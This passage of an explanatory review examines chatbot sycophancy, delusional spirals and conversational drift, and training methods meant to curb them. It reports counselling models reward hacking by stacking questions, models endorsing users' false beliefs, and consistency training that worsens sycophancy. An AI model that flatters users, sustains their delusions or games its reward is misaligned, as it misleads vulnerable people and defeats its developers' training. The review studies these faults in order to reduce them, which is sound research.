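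After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to weighting long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback. The focus on long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it might do little about delusional spirals, since a person in one can be delighted with the chatbot for weeks.

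Nor did the rollback remove the underlying tendency, which Kirgis and colleagues still saw in GPT-4o when they audited ChatGPT later.

### The same model at successive stages

OpenAI's accounts don't show what each stage of training contributed. OLMo is easier to study because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from partway through training. The researchers who catalogued end states in February 2026 ran self-conversations with some of these checkpoints.

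The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. At step 1,000, the copies sent each other the same list of an assistant's duties, followed by a growing chain of postscripts offering more help. By step 6,000, all five conversations ended in verbatim loops. In one of them, each copy kept saying it was glad they shared a commitment to respectful conversation, then asking what was on the other's mind.

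The second stage is preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people or other models prefer. Conversations after this stage developed. One became a programming tutorial and another a fantasy story with an advancing plot. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, conversations from early checkpoints covered gene editing and the glow of vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had dwindled to leaf emoji and lines such as "(Just being. Together.)".

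These checkpoints largely share the same pre-training, so the differences between their end states must come mostly from post-training. The models also repeat assistant talk in their loops, which is evidence against the idea that models in self-conversations simply return to their pre-training habits. A simpler explanation is that supervised fine-tuning had taught the model little besides serving a user, so two assistants talking without a user both offer help and have nothing to request.

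It is less clear why reinforcement learning would make the conversations meditative. This stage is built around answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so a preference for soothing replies among raters isn't an obvious cause. It is just as unclear why bliss disappeared from later Claude models.

A reader of the catalogue measured repetition by compressing the conversation files. A compression program stores repeated text only once, so a file full of loops shrinks more. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that reasons before it replies:

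| Training stage | Files | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | 4 | 17.0 to 53.7 |
| Step 3,000 | 2 | 28.0 to 29.9 |
| Step 6,000 | 3 | 23.3 to 40.3 |
| Step 9,000 | 2 | 34.7 to 35.5 |
| Step 10,790 | 2 | 20.5 to 30.4 |
| Preference training | 1 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100 to 750 | 3 | 14.6 to 17.3 |
| Released model | 1 | 17.3 |

The drop after supervised fine-tuning looks real, since 12 of the 13 files from that stage have higher ratios than every later file. The older OLMo 2 also drops, from 20.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 16.5 after preference training and 15.0 in the final model. The ratios show no visible trend within supervised fine-tuning. The four files from step 1,000 differ by a factor of three, so the catalogue's description of step 6,000 as the low point may just reflect which runs were read.

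The compression ratios are a rough measure for other reasons too. Ordinary English prose has a ratio of about 3 or 4, but even the varied conversations of Claude and GPT-5.2 have ratios of 10 to 12, so the files may store some text more than once. Mixed conversations have ratios between 3 and 4, but this could be because their files contain fewer conversations.

Another reader suggested measuring how many turns a model's conversations with itself last before they degenerate, and using that number to guide training. The number could be a useful warning sign and easy to measure, but rewarding models for increasing it would teach them to keep talking. In many of these conversations it makes more sense to stop, as copies of Opus 4 did when they could.

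### Scoring whole conversations

If scores for single replies miss the loop, one remedy is *multi-turn reinforcement learning*, in which the model holds an entire conversation during training and is rewarded at every turn. The model then learns from contexts that include its own earlier replies.

Training on whole conversations doesn't fix a flawed reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes counselling models that learned to score well by exploiting flaws in their reward. For example, they stacked several questions in one reply or offered the client options to pick from. When researchers switched from single replies to whole conversations with a simulated client, the model still exploited some of the same patterns. It did better when they added a penalty for each new trick as it appeared.

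A sycophantic reward could do more damage when a model is trained on whole conversations instead of single replies. If every thumbs-up in a conversation counts toward the reward, the model is also rewarded for making the user easier to please in later turns.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward tied to a fixed description rather than to anyone's approval. They worked on simulated users, which also drift; a model playing a depressed patient, for instance, may become cheerful after one kind remark from the therapist. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a patient, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner for casual conversation.

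They defined three measures. Let r₁ to r_T be the simulated user's lines, P the description of its character, and J(x, y) a judge model's verdict on whether y is consistent with x (1 for yes, 0 for no). Then

prompt-to-line consistency = average over t of J(P, r_t)

line-to-line consistency = average over t ≥ 2 of the lowest J(r_i, r_t) for any earlier line i

The first measure is agreement with the character's description. The second gives a line a score of 0 if it contradicts any earlier line. For the third, the judge answers questions about the character based on the conversation up to each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the description.

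The reward was prompt-to-line consistency. In 40 new conversations of 10 to 60 turns, the trained model scored 58.5% higher than the original model in casual conversation, 37.6% higher as the patient and 20.6% higher as the student. The original model averaged 0.619 in casual conversation, so the trained model's score there was about 0.98. The multi-turn method also beat supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from a fixed set of conversations. Scores stayed high in the longer conversations, which is the most important result for drift.

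These scores come from the measure used as the reward, so the model may partly have learned what satisfies the judge. Human ratings were consistent with the scores, but they covered only ten of the trained model's conversations. Averaging over turns also hides whether a patient who breaks character returns to it. A patient who breaks character only at turns 3 and 7 of a ten-turn conversation scores 0.8, the same as one who does so only at turns 9 and 10.

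Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise reasonable changes in a simulated character. Real patients sometimes improve after good advice, but training with this reward favours simulated patients that stay ill. In tests of delusional spirals, a simulated user trained this way would be hard to talk out of a belief, whatever the chatbot did.

They trained the user's side of the conversation, but the same method could train an assistant. P would then describe the assistant's intended character, including its honesty.

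*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains the assistant directly against sycophancy. It argues that a single score mixes up two faults, giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence in the context. Its reward therefore has five parts, for resisting pressure, following the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement, and being factually correct. The training data pair neutral questions with versions that add pressure at three levels of authority, and vary which side the evidence supports. Sycophancy fell in all five models. It also fell by up to 17 points on an existing test that uses a form of pressure absent from the training.

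Resistance to authority might not carry over to other kinds of pressure. In *SPINE* (Huang, 2026), a test of up to 25 turns, emotional appeals were associated with more loss of a correct position than other tactics were. Running the model trained with the five-part reward through that test would show whether it keeps resisting or only gives in later.

### Keeping a trait out of the weights

A developer may also want to train on useful data that carries an unwanted trait, such as helpful replies that flatter. *Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines a persona vector as the average activity inside a model when it shows a trait minus the average when it doesn't. Software can find the vector from only a written description of the trait.

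*Preventative steering* adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the training replies have a sycophancy level of 5, measured along this vector, and the model's own level is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to make up the difference of 4. If the developer adds 4 using the vector, the model's replies already match the data's level of sycophancy, so fine-tuning does little to make the weights more sycophantic. After training, the developer stops adding the vector and the level returns to about 1.

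Real networks are more complicated than this example, and the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against. The method also suits imitation better than reinforcement learning, because example replies contain a fixed amount of flattery, which the vector can supply. A reward that keeps rising with flattery would still push the weights towards more of it.

Unlike activation capping, preventative steering needs no extra computation once the model is in use. But it relies on a vector to measure the trait, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the meaning of a direction can change over a conversation. A model could therefore finish training with its usual level of sycophancy in first replies and still become more sycophantic by turn 50.

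### Retraining GPT-5 for sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to psychosis and mania, to suicide and self-harm, and to emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies or rating models' replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the August version. The table shows how often a grading model found no violation of OpenAI's policies.

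| Test set | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These gains probably overstate the improvement, especially in the first two rows. OpenAI built those test sets for this launch around cases its existing models handled badly, so almost any new model would have done somewhat better. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller but still substantial improvement, with 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies across the three areas. They agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

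Some outside evidence also comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who saw a large improvement in the API version between August and October. The retraining seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in long conversations, measured on a new set of difficult cases based on real situations. It gives this figure only for self-harm and suicide, so the figure doesn't show whether the model is also reliable in long delusional or romantic conversations. OpenAI gives no baseline either, though it says the new model stays safe more reliably in long conversations than before.

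It also doesn't specify whether the 95% is a share of replies or of conversations. If it is a share of replies, and failures are independent, a 50-reply conversation would have a 92% chance of at least one bad reply.

### Consistent with what?

Some researchers want to train models to be more consistent, and others worry that this would lock a chatbot into its mistakes. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for consistency. They argue that developers train and test each reply separately, although many faults show up only when replies to related inputs are compared. One of their examples is sycophancy. If a model judges an essay more kindly when the user mentions having written it, each answer may look reasonable until the two are compared.

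One proposal is to train directly on pairs of inputs that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences. The model scores 0 if its two answers mean the same thing and −1 if they don't. Training would maximise this score together with an ordinary reward for being helpful and correct. Without that reward, the model could get a perfect score by giving everyone the same empty answer.

Mehta and colleagues see a danger in this kind of work because self-consistency, though useful, can make a chatbot stick to a false belief. In their chat logs, the chatbot's influence on itself did the most to sustain delusions.

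Their fitted model predicts that, for a chatbot whose starting tendency is one standard deviation above average, about 89% of messages will end up endorsing delusions. Halving the chatbot's response to the user's delusional messages lowers the figure only to 87%, while halving its influence on itself lowers it to 24%. The real difference is probably smaller, because the estimate of self-influence may include the effect of the topic staying the same.

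Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what a reply must be consistent with. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 replies about a false theory, its instructions require honesty, and it rejects the theory when asked in a fresh conversation. The last column of the table shows the share of replies that match its answer in the fresh conversation.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Line-to-line consistency | Prompt-to-line consistency | Match with fresh answer |
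|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the theory throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Endorses it ten times, then rejects it | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects it throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A line-to-line reward favours a chatbot that never admits its mistake over one that does, which is what Mehta and colleagues warn about. The other two measures reward the correction. The proposal by Pres and colleagues is closest to the measure in the last column, since it compares answers across contexts rather than across the turns of one conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure in the middle column as their reward. So the warning applies fully only to training with a line-to-line reward, which neither of the other two papers relies on for its main argument or result.

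Matching the fresh answer also has problems. A user who mentioned a nut allergy at turn 3 needs a different recipe at turn 20 from the one a stranger would get. Developers would have to choose pairs in which the earlier conversation doesn't affect the right answer, which can be hard to judge when the conversation is emotional. A model whose answers support a false theory in every context would also get a perfect score.

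Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models, each deliberately given one of four faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking and a broad tendency to give harmful advice, but it tended to make sycophancy worse. In the sycophancy test, a user proposed a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and asked whether it was right.

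This is partly because many of these methods generate several replies, pick the one with the highest score (often the model's own confidence), and train on that. Africa and Mani prove that this strengthens a fault if higher-scoring replies are more likely to have it, and weakens it if they are less likely to. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies are sycophantic. If these are always the most confident ones, picking the most confident of three replies selects a sycophantic one 66% of the time. If they are always the least confident, it selects one less than 3% of the time.

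One of the seven methods closely resembles what Pres and colleagues propose for sycophancy. The model answers a neutral version of the question, then learns to give the same answer when the user has stated an opinion. This method also made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, training reduced sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs, but each method had at most 27 sycophancy runs, and a share of 42% is compatible with no effect. The models had also been deliberately trained to be sycophantic using narrow examples, so an ordinary chatbot might respond differently.

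### Training a model to recover

Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful message, since with billions of messages a week some harmful ones are inevitable. Developers could train this ability as well as test it:

1. The model holds long conversations with simulated users, some of them suggestible.
2. When it endorses something false, the conversation continues with that reply still in the context.
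3. The reward depends on whether the next ten or so replies are correct, and not on whether they agree with what came before.

The third step could use the model's own answer in a fresh conversation as the target, which was the better answer in Luthra's experiment. This training would address both concerns by making the model less dependent on its own transcript and therefore more consistent across contexts, as Pres and colleagues want.

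The main risk is that the model learns to reverse itself whenever someone objects. A chatbot that retracts a false claim looks much like one that abandons a true claim under pressure, and the small models in *TRUTH DECAY* already abandoned true claims far too easily. The training would need as many conversations in which the user disputes a correct reply as conversations in which the user disputes a false one. The reward for factual correctness in *Pressure, What Pressure?* could help separate the two cases.

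Some existing work comes close to this. Abdulhai and colleagues trained simulated patients on conversations that included the patients' own lapses, and rewarded each return to character. However, the average scores don't show whether a patient slips less often or recovers sooner. The counselling models also continued from their own bad turns, but the reward failed to mark many of those turns as bad. In Anthropic's prefilling tests, Haiku 4.5 recovered from sycophancy most often, perhaps because it was trained to push back, but Anthropic didn't compare it with a version without this training.

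It is also unknown how long a correction would last. Mehta and colleagues modelled only messages that endorse delusions and left the effect of refusals and corrections to future work. If a correction influences a chatbot's later replies as strongly as an endorsement does, a few corrections in a row could keep the conversation from returning to the delusion. If endorsements have more influence, the chatbot would have to correct itself repeatedly, and training would have to reward corrections late in a conversation as well as the first one.
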